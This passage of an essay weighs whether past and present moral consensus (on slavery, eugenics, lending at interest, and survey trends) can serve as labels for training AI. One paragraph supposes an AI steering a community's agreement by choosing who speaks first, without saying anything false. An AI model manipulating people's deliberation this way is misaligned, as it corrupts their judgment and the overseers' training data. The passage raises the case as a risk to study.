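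Developers could use the psychological part of the theory without accepting inclusion as the measure of progress. If a government invents a foreign threat and people become less willing to treat foreigners as equals, the resulting consensus fails the requirement of accurate information. But if foreigners really are raiding the border, the fear is accurate, and the checklist gives us no reason to discount the harsher view. To discount it, we would also need to argue that people judge better when they are safe, since safety may only make generosity easier.

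The theory also gives a reason not to trust a label just because it is recent. Buchanan and Powell say the trend towards justice is not inevitable, and perhaps not even probable. If the world became poorer and more dangerous by 2100, people might agree on a narrower morality than they did in 2000, and a developer who always used the latest consensus would adopt that narrower morality.

In later work, Buchanan observes that tribalism involves portraying outsiders as incapable of reasoning. This makes exclusion hard to correct, because a group denied a hearing on these grounds has difficulty showing that it can reason. The planter's claim that Africans could not govern themselves, for example, was used to justify both slavery and not asking the enslaved about it.

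### Learning to extend values as people do

If moral correctness depends partly on how humans reflect, an AI could reason consistently and still reach answers that are wrong for us. Carlsmith's idea of human-like philosophy addresses this possibility. He sees philosophy partly as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AIs will often have to do. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practice to that question. People may still care that an AI uses the human method because it is theirs, even if they can't say exactly what that method is.

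Teaching philosophy to an AI might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith adds that different people might extend their values differently even after reflection, so developers would still have to decide whose method to teach.

A retrospective label records the conclusion people reached, but little about how they reached it. Two models could both classify slavery as wrong, one because it causes suffering and the other because people own their own labour. They would get the same score on the slavery question but might give different answers about how to treat pigs. Carlsmith suggests training on good examples of philosophical reasoning in practice, in which someone has to apply a principle to a new case they actually face. A slaveholder's letters explaining why he decided to free the people he owned would be closer to this than the verdict that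 slavery was wrong.

A correct answer also might not show that the model would use human-like reasoning when it mattered. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of such reasoning, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it.

Carlsmith's main example of a question with very high stakes is manipulation. An AI might be able to predict how people's answers to a question will change depending on how it presents the question. In the community deciding about lifelong service, such an AI could determine what the undecided members come to believe by choosing who speaks first, without saying anything false. If developers used this agreement as a label, they would be training AI on opinions that an AI had chosen. Williams's principle would rule this out most clearly if the question were how much power AI should have.

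## Historical cases: slavery, eugenics and lending at interest

On most accounts of moral correctness, the value of a consensus depends partly on how people reached it, and historians can often find that out. From the records on slavery, eugenics and lending at interest, we can learn what people agreed on before and after the change, who changed their minds and why. We can also work out which label a developer would have given at different dates.

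### Slavery: what argument could and couldn't do

*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) says that throughout the 18th century, most Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade considered it impossible to change. The Catholic Church taught until at least 1860 that owning another person was not a sin. *Development in Moral Doctrine* (Noonan, 1993) quotes the American bishop Francis Kenrick, who wrote in 1841 that even if traders had brought Africans to America unjustly, the passage of time had removed any defect in their owners' title. In 1866, a year after the United States abolished slavery, the Vatican's doctrinal office still ruled that buying and selling slaves did not violate natural law.

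The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) argues in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* that the belief that people have a right not to be enslaved became a nearly worldwide consensus during the 19th century. Smyth (2020), in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, dates the wide acceptance of a broader view, that people should be free from domination in general, to 1948 at the earliest. A developer could therefore label the narrow claim about slavery much earlier than the broad one.

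In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson asks how we can tell whether the change was moral learning without assuming that our present view is right. She proposes examining how the change came about. If people changed their norms by correcting their biases, or by trying out new ways of living and seeing how they worked, we have some reason to think the new norms are better.

By that standard, much of the moral philosophy that abolitionists used did badly. Anderson (2015) argues in *Moral bias and corrective practices* that abstract principles such as the Golden Rule did little to correct slavery's defenders, because the defenders accepted the principles but disputed how they applied. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves failed for a similar reason. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and president of Brown University, asked whether a master would be willing to be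 enslaved on the same grounds on which he held his own slaves.

In his 1856 *Essay on Liberty and Slavery*, Albert Taylor Bledsoe, a professor of mathematics in Virginia, answered the objection that masters would not be willing to be enslaved themselves. He agreed that they would not, but said that masters held slaves on the ground that the slaves were unfit for self-control, whereas Southern masters believed they could manage their own affairs. He added that they would equally oppose enslaving any other race they considered fit for freedom. Bledsoe could thus accept that like cases should be treated alike while falsely denying that masters and slaves were alike in their fitness for freedom.

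Wayland's argument persuaded some slaveholders. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) discusses William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who set out to refute the argument in 1835 and found that he could not. He eventually freed the people he owned and moved to Ohio. But the South still had nearly 400,000 slaveholders in 1860, so conversions like his did not end slavery.

Anderson thinks that "contention" did more. She uses the word for practices that challenge a rule and disrupt life under it, including lawsuits, protests, boycotts and revolts. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she discusses the claim that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in large numbers asking to be enslaved. This would be very unlikely if the claim were true, so each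 escape was further evidence against it. People who could not publish a reply to Bledsoe could still challenge slavery by leaving a plantation or breaking its tools.

Anderson also treats resistance as direct evidence that slavery was wrong. As a contractualist, she holds that the right principles are those everyone could accept, and people who rebel against a rule show that they don't accept it. But slaveholders resisted abolition too, and eleven states seceded and fought a war largely to keep slavery. Anderson can reply that contention corrects the biases of the powerful only when it comes from people with less power, and that we can usually tell who has power without first deciding who is right. On other moral theories, resistance is mainly evidence of how badly people suffered, which matters to almost any argument about whether slavery was wrong but doesn't settle the question.

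The order of events also supports her view. John Newton was a devout Christian who already knew the Golden Rule, yet he captained slave ships without scruples. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to regard the trade with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Smyth cites a similar case from the history of torture. Sweden acted against torture in 1734 and Prussia in 1740, before the 1764 book by Cesare Beccaria that historians often credit with its abolition. Beccaria himself mentioned both countries.

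Anderson's treatment of the Marquis de Condorcet, the mathematician who proved the jury theorem, is less convincing. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but proposed to free slaves over several decades so that their owners would not lose their fortunes. Anderson attributes the difference to racial bias. That may be right, but giving women the vote would not have bankrupted anyone, so Condorcet might have made the same exception for any reform that destroyed so much property.

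Contention can also make opponents more stubborn. Southern writers had once mostly tolerated slavery as an evil they could not easily end. After 1831, when the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison founded *The Liberator* and Nat Turner led a slave revolt, they increasingly defended it as a moral good, which EBSCO describes as partly a response to the Northern abolitionists. So contention seems to have persuaded mainly bystanders, at least in the South.

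### One country, or one movement?

The United States is a weak basis for a general theory of moral learning, because it is only one country and an unusual one, having ended slavery after a civil war. Anderson's emphasis on resistance by the oppressed also fits some later reforms poorly. Many countries now have laws that protect infants and animals, although neither group could campaign for them.

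Britain is the obvious comparison. A small group in London began to campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s. The historian Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that the American Revolution and its aftermath had created favourable conditions. The campaigners promoted the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, a former slave who joined them on lecture tours. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, and many households stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Most of these people had never met a slave and had little to gain from abolition.

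In Britain, then, testimony and argument changed many minds without mass resistance at home, though resistance in the colonies still mattered. Enslaved people overthrew French rule in Haiti, and the Jamaican revolt of 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. The British case supports Anderson's view that people need to hear from those a practice harms, but argument played a larger role in it than in the American case.

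How freely people could debate slavery affected the pace of abolition. When Britain went to war with France in 1793, people treated protest against the status quo as unpatriotic, Burton notes, and the campaign suffered. Parliament banned the slave trade only in 1807 and passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire in 1833. A grader who read the fall in petitions after 1793 as a change of moral opinion would have been wrong, because the cause was fear.

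The 1833 act also shows how much a label depends on the wording of the question. Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million, roughly 40% of the government's annual spending. It paid the enslaved nothing and required most of them to keep working for their former owners for several more years. A grader in 1833 would have given "slavery should end" the same label as a grader in 2000, but would also have marked "the owners deserve compensation" as right, which few people would do now. The payment is also a rough measure of how many owners remained unpersuaded, because Parliament would hardly have needed to pay so much to people who thought they had no claim.

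The British and American cases are not independent. British and American abolitionists read one another's pamphlets, and the British campaign set off movements elsewhere, according to *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017). 80,000 Hours reports Brown's view that no other civilisation produced a lasting campaign against slavery, which he takes as a sign that abolition was contingent. If he is right, the worldwide consensus goes back largely to one movement. However, the failure of earlier societies to reach the antislavery view is weak evidence against it, because slaves in Rome could not petition the Senate, and those who rebelled usually died.

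### Force against a practice and force against a belief

Slavery ended in large part through military force. Over about sixty years, a British naval squadron off West Africa seized some 1,600 slave ships and freed around 150,000 people. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to attack slavers, and Brazil outlawed the import of slaves that year. In the United States, the Union army ended slavery by winning the Civil War. Few people think this use of force discredits the later agreement that slavery was wrong.

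This is because the force was aimed at what people did. In 1866 a former slaveholder could no longer own anyone, but he could still say that slavery had been just, and many did. Bledsoe went on defending the Southern cause in print after the war. Around 1920, a guide endorsed by Confederate veterans told schools and libraries to reject any textbook that called slaveholders cruel. Agreement about abolition came decades after abolition itself, and defenders of slavery had plenty of opportunity to make their case in between.

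Before the war, Southerners had often used force against antislavery views. In 1835, a mob in Charleston seized abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them. Several states made it a crime to circulate such writing or to teach slaves to read. These actions restricted what people could learn and say, so the prewar Southern consensus fails Williams's test far more clearly than the later consensus does.

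Forcing people to give up a practice can also change their beliefs about it. After slavery ended in the United States in 1865, nobody there had a fortune in slaves to protect, and freed people could testify more openly about how their owners had treated them. Both changes removed sources of bias. Children also grew up thinking of the absence of slavery as normal, but that would have happened after any ban, right or wrong. Before labeling a change that began with force as progress or drift, a developer should check whether people could safely argue for restoring the old practice, and whether they lost that argument.

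The naval campaign also makes the dates of laws and treaties a worse guide to opinion, since a government might have signed only because a British fleet was offshore.

### Eugenics: a consensus that a free society reversed

Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who had children. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. Surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws. The number of American colleges that taught eugenics rose from 44 in 1914 to 376 in 1928. Supporters of eugenics included leading biologists, Theodore Roosevelt and the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb.

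In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The state wanted to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classed as feeble-minded, like her mother and her baby daughter. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." He reasoned from practices that his readers already accepted. He argued that the state could ask its best citizens to die in war, so it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who burdened it, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilisation.

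This kind of consistency reasoning often helps to correct moral beliefs, but here it supported a grave injustice. Holmes's comparison was poor because vaccination protects the person who receives it and leaves her free to have children. His facts were also wrong. Buck's foster parents had sent her to an institution after, by her account, their nephew raped her and she became pregnant. Her daughter later made the honour roll at school. Buck's own lawyer had served on the institution's board and called no witnesses in her defence.

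If a developer in 1925 had asked a panel of American experts on heredity to grade an 1875 opinion that the state may never sterilise people against their will, the panel would probably have marked it wrong without any coercion. People were free to dissent. G. K. Chesterton had published a book against eugenics in 1922, and Indiana's highest court had struck down that state's sterilisation law in 1921. That freedom did not prevent the bad label. The developer would have found better reasons to withhold it by asking whether the people affected by sterilisation had taken part in the argument and whether the experts had accurate information about them.

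In 1930 the Pope condemned compulsory sterilisation, and in 1931 the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against letting a member introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation. The Catholic Church was late to condemn slavery but early to condemn compulsory sterilisation, so a group's record on one moral question may be a poor guide to its reliability on another.

Some of the relevant science was available before the peak of support. In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how slowly sterilisation would remove a trait that appears only in people who inherit the gene for it from both parents. If q is the frequency of the gene, and no one with the trait has children, its frequency after n generations is

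q_n = q / (1 + nq).

If no one with a recessive trait had children, reducing it from 1 person in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 22 generations. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years, because most carriers show no sign of the trait and go on having children.

The statistician R. A. Fisher, a eugenicist, continued the argument in 1924 by pointing out that sterilisation would reduce feeble-mindedness by about 17% in the first generation alone, which the same formula confirms. Whether that would justify operating on thousands of people against their will is a moral question that no calculation about genes could answer. Both men also based their calculations on the false assumption that feeble-mindedness was a single inherited trait.

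The dates only partly fit the common claim that the Nazis discredited eugenics. Germany passed its sterilisation law in 1933, and its doctors sterilised about 400,000 people. In a *Fortune* poll of 1937, about two-thirds of Americans still supported compulsory sterilisation of "mental defectives". Meanwhile, geneticists were criticising the science, and in 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association found little basis for compulsory laws. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilising certain criminals, but it did not overturn *Buck v. Bell*. After the war, eugenics lost its reputation faster than officials gave up the practice. North Carolina sterilised most of its victims after 1945, and Sweden kept its law until the 1970s. Japan passed a new law in 1948 and repealed its provisions for forced sterilisation only in 1996.

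The fall in eugenics' reputation after 1945 is fairly weak evidence that it was wrong, because people tend to drop ideas associated with a defeated enemy whether or not the ideas are sound. The changes of the 1970s are better evidence, because people who had suffered from the policy had a large part in judging it for the first time. A federally funded clinic in Alabama had sterilised Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, two Black girls aged 14 and 12. Their family sued in 1973 and drew national attention to the practice. Patients and disabled people were also campaigning against their treatment in institutions.

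Today's consensus against eugenics covers coercion by the state. Some critics also use the word for parents choosing among embryos for reasons other than serious disease, and people still disagree about whether parents may do this. A developer who gave "eugenics" a single label of "wrong" would be applying a judgment about forced surgery to embryo selection, on which there is no consensus.

### Lending at interest: learning, accommodation or a different question?

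Noonan recounts that from at least 1150 to 1550, popes, three church councils and theologians taught without dissent that seeking any profit on a loan was the mortal sin of usury. Thomas Aquinas explained this by comparing money with wine, which we consume when we use it. He thought a lender who asked for interest was charging twice for one thing, like a seller who charged for wine and then again for drinking it.

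Few people now object to earning interest on savings, but the ban on lending at interest did not disappear in a single reversal. As *Usury Redux* explains, theologians had long allowed a lender to claim compensation for a loss the loan caused him, and some also allowed it for profit he gave up by lending. Suppose a merchant could use 100 florins to buy land and rent it out for 5 florins a year. If he lent the money to a neighbour instead, these theologians would let him charge 5 florins a year for the lost rent, but nothing for the loan itself.

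This exception was narrow when few people had anywhere to invest. As markets grew, almost anyone with savings could have earned something elsewhere, so the exception came to cover most loans. Noonan's earlier book, quoted in Catholic Answers' *Did the Church Change Its Stance on Usury?*, says that by 1750 the Catholic theorists and their critics both approved of the common practice. From the 1820s, Rome told confessors not to trouble people who took moderate interest. Catholic Exchange quotes the Catholic Encyclopedia of 1912, which said that a lender no longer had to ask whether he had lost anything by lending.

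On one reading, people learned that lenders bear costs and risks that early theologians underestimated, and that credit can help the borrower too. On this reading the medieval ban was always a mistake, and a retrospective label of "wrong" would be correct.

Another reading is that the Church gave way to commerce. Catholic Exchange calls the change a complete reversal and links it to the development of sophisticated monetary institutions. The timing fits, since lenders found ways around the ban long before theologians approved. But the timing is also consistent with moral learning, because centuries of ordinary lending gave people evidence about its effects that Aquinas did not have.

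People may also have been judging different things. Crisis Magazine's *Did the Church Change Its Doctrine on Usury?* argues that the understanding of money changed while the doctrine stayed the same. A typical medieval loan might go to a peasant whose harvest had failed, while a modern one might pay for a factory. Noonan grants that the old rule still stands if we read it narrowly, as a ban on profit without a just title. But he points out that lenders are now presumed to have such a title, and that the command to lend "hoping nothing thereby" has lost its central place. Attitudes therefore changed, even if the formal rule survived.

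In *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, the philosopher Wilson thinks that humanity learned through discussion, protest and experiment that slavery is wrong. But she doubts that we could learn whether families or care homes should look after the old, because each system suits its own surroundings. Lending at interest seems to fall between these two cases. A ban on interest may have protected people in a village with one moneylender and no bankruptcy law, but it would do much more harm in an economy that depends on credit.

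Separating loans to people in need from commercial loans removes much of the apparent reversal on lending at interest. Most people in 1300 would have condemned charging a starving neighbour 40% interest on a loan of grain, and most would condemn it today. Many countries still cap interest rates for this reason. Moral opinion clearly changed on charging a prosperous merchant 5%. A model trained on the single label "lending at interest is permissible" could learn that medieval critics were wrong about the starving neighbour as well.

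Neither the medieval consensus against lending at interest nor the later one accepting it came from an especially good process. In the early 14th century, the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who stubbornly claimed usury was no sin should be punished as a heretic, and heretics who persisted or relapsed could be put to death. Because dissent was punished, the unanimity of medieval theologians is poor evidence that usury was wrong. Later writers could disagree more safely, but by then many people earned or paid interest and had a stake in the answer. The later consensus is also not worldwide, since many Muslims still consider interest forbidden.

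### How the labels depend on the date

The table shows the labels a grader would probably have given three statements, based on prevailing opinion in western Europe and the United States.

| Statement | 1500 | 1750 | 1850 | 1925 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person may own another | Right | Right | No label: opinion divided | Wrong | Wrong |
| The state may sterilise people it considers unfit | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Right, according to most American experts | Wrong |
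| A lender may charge moderate interest | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Waiting longer would not reliably have avoided the bad labels. If developers had required an agreement to last a century before using it, they would have rejected eugenics in 1925. But they would have accepted slavery in 1750, after thousands of years of general approval, and the ban on interest in 1500. The changes also don't follow a single direction that a model could continue. Noonan observes that the Church came to permit lending at interest, which it had forbidden, and stopped permitting slavery. It also came to forbid the persecution of heretics, which it had once required.

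We cannot use three cases chosen in this way to estimate how often later consensus is right. Philosophers pick abolition because almost everyone agrees on it. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* calls it their favourite example, and says that if anything counts as moral progress, abolition does. Eugenics is famous because people reversed their verdict on it. Even if we had drawn three labels at random and found one of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The table also treats the 2000 column as final, but a developer in 1925 would have trusted the 1925 column just as much.

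The cases also cannot show how to weigh who took part in an argument against what facts they had. Slavery, eugenics and lending differ in nearly every respect, and many different weightings would fit only three outcomes equally well.

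## Surveys and texts: which moral opinions changed, and how

Surveys measure opinion on dozens of moral questions, including many that philosophers would not pick as examples of progress. They also measure opinion directly, while the dates of laws are only indirect evidence of it. The main weakness of surveys is that they are recent. The largest international series began in 1981, after nearly every government had outlawed slavery.

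### Are countries coming to agree?

The World Values Survey is a series of surveys that researchers have now run in 105 countries. For many of its moral questions, people rate an action, such as divorce, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which has language models estimate the answers, reproduces the wording.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the survey to test whether countries' values are converging. They analysed answers to 40 questions about values from 406,185 people in the 76 countries with more than one round of data between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured the spread between countries in each round as the standard deviation of those averages. The spread would fall if countries were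 converging, but it tended to rise on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia.

On these questions, average opinion in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while opinion in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis it rose from 32% to 49%.

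The divergence was clearest over the first five rounds and then levelled off. It also appeared among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so it was not just a result of more varied countries joining the survey. Values in those 33 countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s.

This seems to count against the expectation that moral opinion will converge, though countries can grow apart while moving in the same direction. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) estimated how opinion changed on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They randomly split the societies into two halves 300 times and compared the average changes in each half. The correlation between the halves was always between 0.57 and 0.95, so positions that gained ground in one half tended to gain ground in the other.

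Both findings can be true. Suppose, for example, that the odds that a person accepts homosexuality double every decade in one country and rise by 30% every decade in another.

| | Faster country | Slower country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| After 40 years | 80% | 24% | 56 points |
| After 140 years | Almost 100% | 81% | 19 points |

Researchers with only the first 40 years of data would report rapid divergence, although both countries are heading for the same view. The recent levelling off is consistent with this pattern, because the gap stops growing before it starts to shrink. It would also be consistent with two groups of countries having settled permanently at different levels.

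Surveys may also understate convergence if pollsters drop questions once people agree, because the remaining questions will tend to be those still in dispute. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*).

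### Wealth and region

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to care less about obedience to the group and more about self-expression. Christian Welzel called the newer values "emancipative" and argued that they in turn foster democracy. *Cultural values and digital gap* describes the two men's cultural map, which has one axis running from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. If Inglehart and Welzel are right, poor countries should adopt the values of rich ones as they catch up economically.

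Jackson and Medvedev's results partly support this. Of the factors they tested, similarity in income per head best predicted similar values in every round. But wealth didn't have the same effect everywhere. Among European countries, the richer ones had values further from the world's typical answers. The researchers found no clear link in Asia and Africa, though they had fewer countries to compare there.

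Income per head in both Canada and Hong Kong was about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. On the 0-to-1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Wealth alone can't explain the difference between the two. Inglehart's defenders could reply that values lag behind wealth by a generation, and Hong Kong did move in the predicted direction. Hanson, who explains the liberal trend by rising wealth, would need a similar reply.

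Neighbouring countries' values have become more alike. The standardised effect of geographical closeness on similarity rose from 0.16 in the first survey round to 0.35 in the seventh. If neighbours are learning from or copying one another, agreement among twenty European countries does not amount to twenty independent pieces of evidence.

Many of these questions have no worldwide consensus for a developer to use as a label, and agreement within one country is a poor substitute. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agreed more with one another had a slight tendency to differ more from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians increasingly agree that divorce and abortion are justifiable, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on different values.

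### Do arguments predict which side gains?

Strimling and his colleagues explain the shared direction of change by the kinds of argument each side can use. Most people care about harm, fairness and liberty. Moral conservatives also give weight to authority, loyalty and purity, but moral liberals mostly don't. A position that people can defend by appealing to harm or fairness therefore has a larger potential audience.

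In 2019 the group published its first large test, which covered American opinion on 74 issues. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling says supporters of same-sex marriage appeal to fairness while opponents appeal to authority and purity, so support grew quickly. Euthanasia has powerful arguments on both sides, and opinion on it moved more slowly.

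The researchers measure what they call argument advantage by asking people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. From a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", participants tick those that support their own answer and, separately, those that an opponent would use. If 50% tick an argument for "yes" and 20% tick it for "no", the difference is 0.3 in favour of "yes". The argument advantage is the average of these differences over all the arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, so it runs from −1 to 1. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) reports that supporters and opponents of a position give it nearly the same score.

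That paper also includes a forecast, made before the General Social Survey released its next results, of how American opinion would move on 102 questions. The 2021 survey repeated 60 of them. The forecast got the direction right for 68% of those, compared with 60% for a forecast that extended past trends. It predicted the size of the changes no better than extending trends did, and only slightly better than assuming no change.

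The pandemic had forced the survey online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had also shifted opinion on particular questions. When the researchers left out 14 questions connected with those events, they had the direction right for 76% of the rest, but they had not planned this exclusion in advance.

In the international study, 965 people in the United States and Greece rated the arguments. Across the 33 issues, the correlation between argument advantage and worldwide change was 0.63. The researchers used every suitable question that the surveys had repeated, so the study avoids much of the problem with Huemer's list, which had no rule for choosing issues.

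The correlation depends heavily on a few kinds of issue. Opinion moved in the predicted direction on 19 of the 33 issues, and 13 of those concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles. On 11 it moved the other way, and on the remaining three either the advantage or the change was zero. Most of the misses were on issues where neither side had much of an advantage. One exception is support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, which fell although arguments from harm and fairness strongly favour it. The researchers suggest that growing migration raised concerns that their theory does not cover because it leaves out changing circumstances. Another exception is acceptance of parents beating their children, which rose in the 35 countries with data.

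### Good arguments or receptive listeners?

An argument can persuade people because it is good or because it appeals to what they already value, and argument advantage doesn't distinguish the two. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports an experiment with 375 people and nine issues that tested which arguments persuade which people. Strimling and colleagues take the results to support their assumption that arguments from harm and fairness generally persuade more people, especially liberals. But neither the experiment nor the surveys could show that arguments from purity are worse.

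Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, present a mathematical model of two groups, one with a broader set of values than the other. The population's opinion moves towards the positions that suit the narrower set. In our societies the narrower set happens to be harm and fairness. In a society where some people cared only about purity and the rest cared about purity and fairness equally, the same process would move opinion towards the positions that suit purity.

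The conservatives in the model are also poor witnesses. They find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, so they move only because they hear one side more often. If l is the share of liberals who hold the favoured position and c the share of conservatives who do, then at each step c changes by

Δc = d × s × q × (l − c),

where d is the chance of hearing someone else's argument, s the chance of being swayed by it, and q the share of liberals in the population. The argument advantage does not appear in this equation. Conservatives follow the liberals at the same rate whether the liberals' arguments are strong or weak, much like the blind follower of Goldman's guru. If the model is accurate, the fact that conservatives eventually agree adds almost nothing to the evidence.

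Opinion may also sometimes change first, and the arguments follow. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports a finding by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues that people often use arguments about harm strategically in debates over women's control of their bodies. Strimling's group measured argument advantage only recently, after much of the change had happened. Americans in 1950 might have said that homosexuality was harmful, and people may have come to see it as a question of fairness partly because acceptance grew. The 2021 forecast is better evidence on this point, since the researchers measured the arguments before they saw the change.

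It is unclear how much freedom of speech matters. Strimling told Nautilus that good arguments move public opinion only if people are discussing the question. His group therefore left societies that strongly restrict the press out of its main international analysis, and found correlations of 0.87 on one set of 10 issues and 0.54 on another set of 15. The figure of 0.63 includes the restricted societies, but it also covers more issues, so we can't tell whether censorship weakened the effect. Comparing free and censored societies directly on the same issues would be very useful for judging labels.

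### Changed minds and new generations

Public opinion can change without anyone changing their mind. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly a sixth of adults die and are replaced each decade. If 60% of those who die opposed gay marriage and 20% of the new adults do, opposition falls by about 7 percentage points a decade.

Kiley and Vaisey looked for lasting changes of mind in the General Social Survey, which interviewed some people three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They reasoned that if people really update their views, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people have settled views and merely answer a little differently from one day to the next, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. The model is

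expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and a φ closer to 1 indicates lasting change. There was no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the 183 items studied.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer in the second interview. If all these changes had been temporary or made by mistake, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of having changed their minds permanently.

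Gay rights were an exception, with evidence of lasting change on all six questions. Generational replacement could hardly have been fast enough to explain it. Strimling and colleagues estimate that the odds that a person considers homosexuality justifiable grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade worldwide, which would raise the share holding this view from 50% to 66% in ten years. For replacement alone to produce that shift, the share would have to be more than 90 percentage points higher among new adults than among those who died.

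*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* goes further and argues that American opinion on moral issues in general has changed too fast for differences between generations to explain. This conflicts less with Kiley and Vaisey's results than it seems to, because their model counts a shift that is the same for everyone in the constant α, which leaves φ unaffected. Their data also follow each person for only four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, drew on six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that people's attitudes change after major life transitions.

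A shift in opinion is weaker evidence of reflection when it comes from younger generations replacing older ones than when it comes from people changing their minds. Someone who opposed gay marriage for thirty years and now supports it has held both views and can compare the reasons for them, whereas someone who grew up among supporters may never have heard a serious case against it.

But replacement doesn't rule out reflection, since young people may have thought hard about a question before they turned 18 and could join the survey. On whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, for example, Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change among people up to the age of 30 and none among older people. People can also change their minds without reflection. Kiley and Vaisey connect the shift on gay rights with changes in the views of political leaders, including Barack Obama, and some voters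 may have just followed their party. To learn whether reflection played a part, researchers would have to ask the people who changed what persuaded them, and whether they could still state the case for their old view.

### Moral sentiment in two centuries of print

For the years before polling, researchers can look for moral attitudes in old books. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses Google Books and a corpus of historical American English. The method represents each word in each period as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers compare a target word with groups of "seed" words whose moral meaning is clear, such as words for fairness or cruelty, to find the closest group. They use this to estimate whether people treated a topic as a moral matter, whether they saw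 it as good or bad, and which moral concern they connected it with.

The researchers traced slavery and democracy in this way from 1800 to 2000. The word "democracy" moved from the vocabulary of authority to that of fairness. They also compared their method with a 2013 Pew Research Center survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality. This comparison can test the method only on modern opinion, because no survey from 1800 exists.

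A word can also move from one moral category to another because its meaning changed. "Humiliation" moved from the vocabulary of authority to that of harm, but in 1800 it often meant humbling oneself before God, and governments proclaimed days of "fasting and humiliation". The shift may therefore be weak evidence that people came to disapprove of humiliating others.

The more serious weakness is that print records the views of those who could publish. About four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, but the books of the time contain far more of Bledsoe's opinion of slavery than of theirs. The printed record could also change because different people were writing. If abolitionists set up more presses, print would become more hostile to slavery even if no slaveholder had changed his mind. Historical language models trained on these texts inherit the same bias.

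### Forty years of evidence about centuries

Forty years of surveys can show that a trend exists, which issues it covers and whether individuals are changing their minds. Researchers can also test explanations of the trend by predicting future survey results. Strimling's group has published forecasts for American opinion up to 2030, and each new survey can provide evidence for or against the group's theory. Forty years is too short for Schwitzgebel's test for an arc of history, which needs centuries of data.

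None of this shows where opinion will settle. A survey of educated Americans from 1890 to 1930, for example, would probably have found support for compulsory sterilisation growing over those 40 years, but later generations reversed the trend.

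## Experiments on reflection, indoctrination and social pressure

Surveys show that moral opinion changed, but seldom why. Experiments can identify causes by comparing people who heard an argument, studied a certain textbook or learned of a court ruling with similar people who did not. If beliefs produced by reflection differ detectably from those produced by pressure, developers could check a past consensus for these differences before using it as a training label.

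### Lessons on the ethics of eating meat

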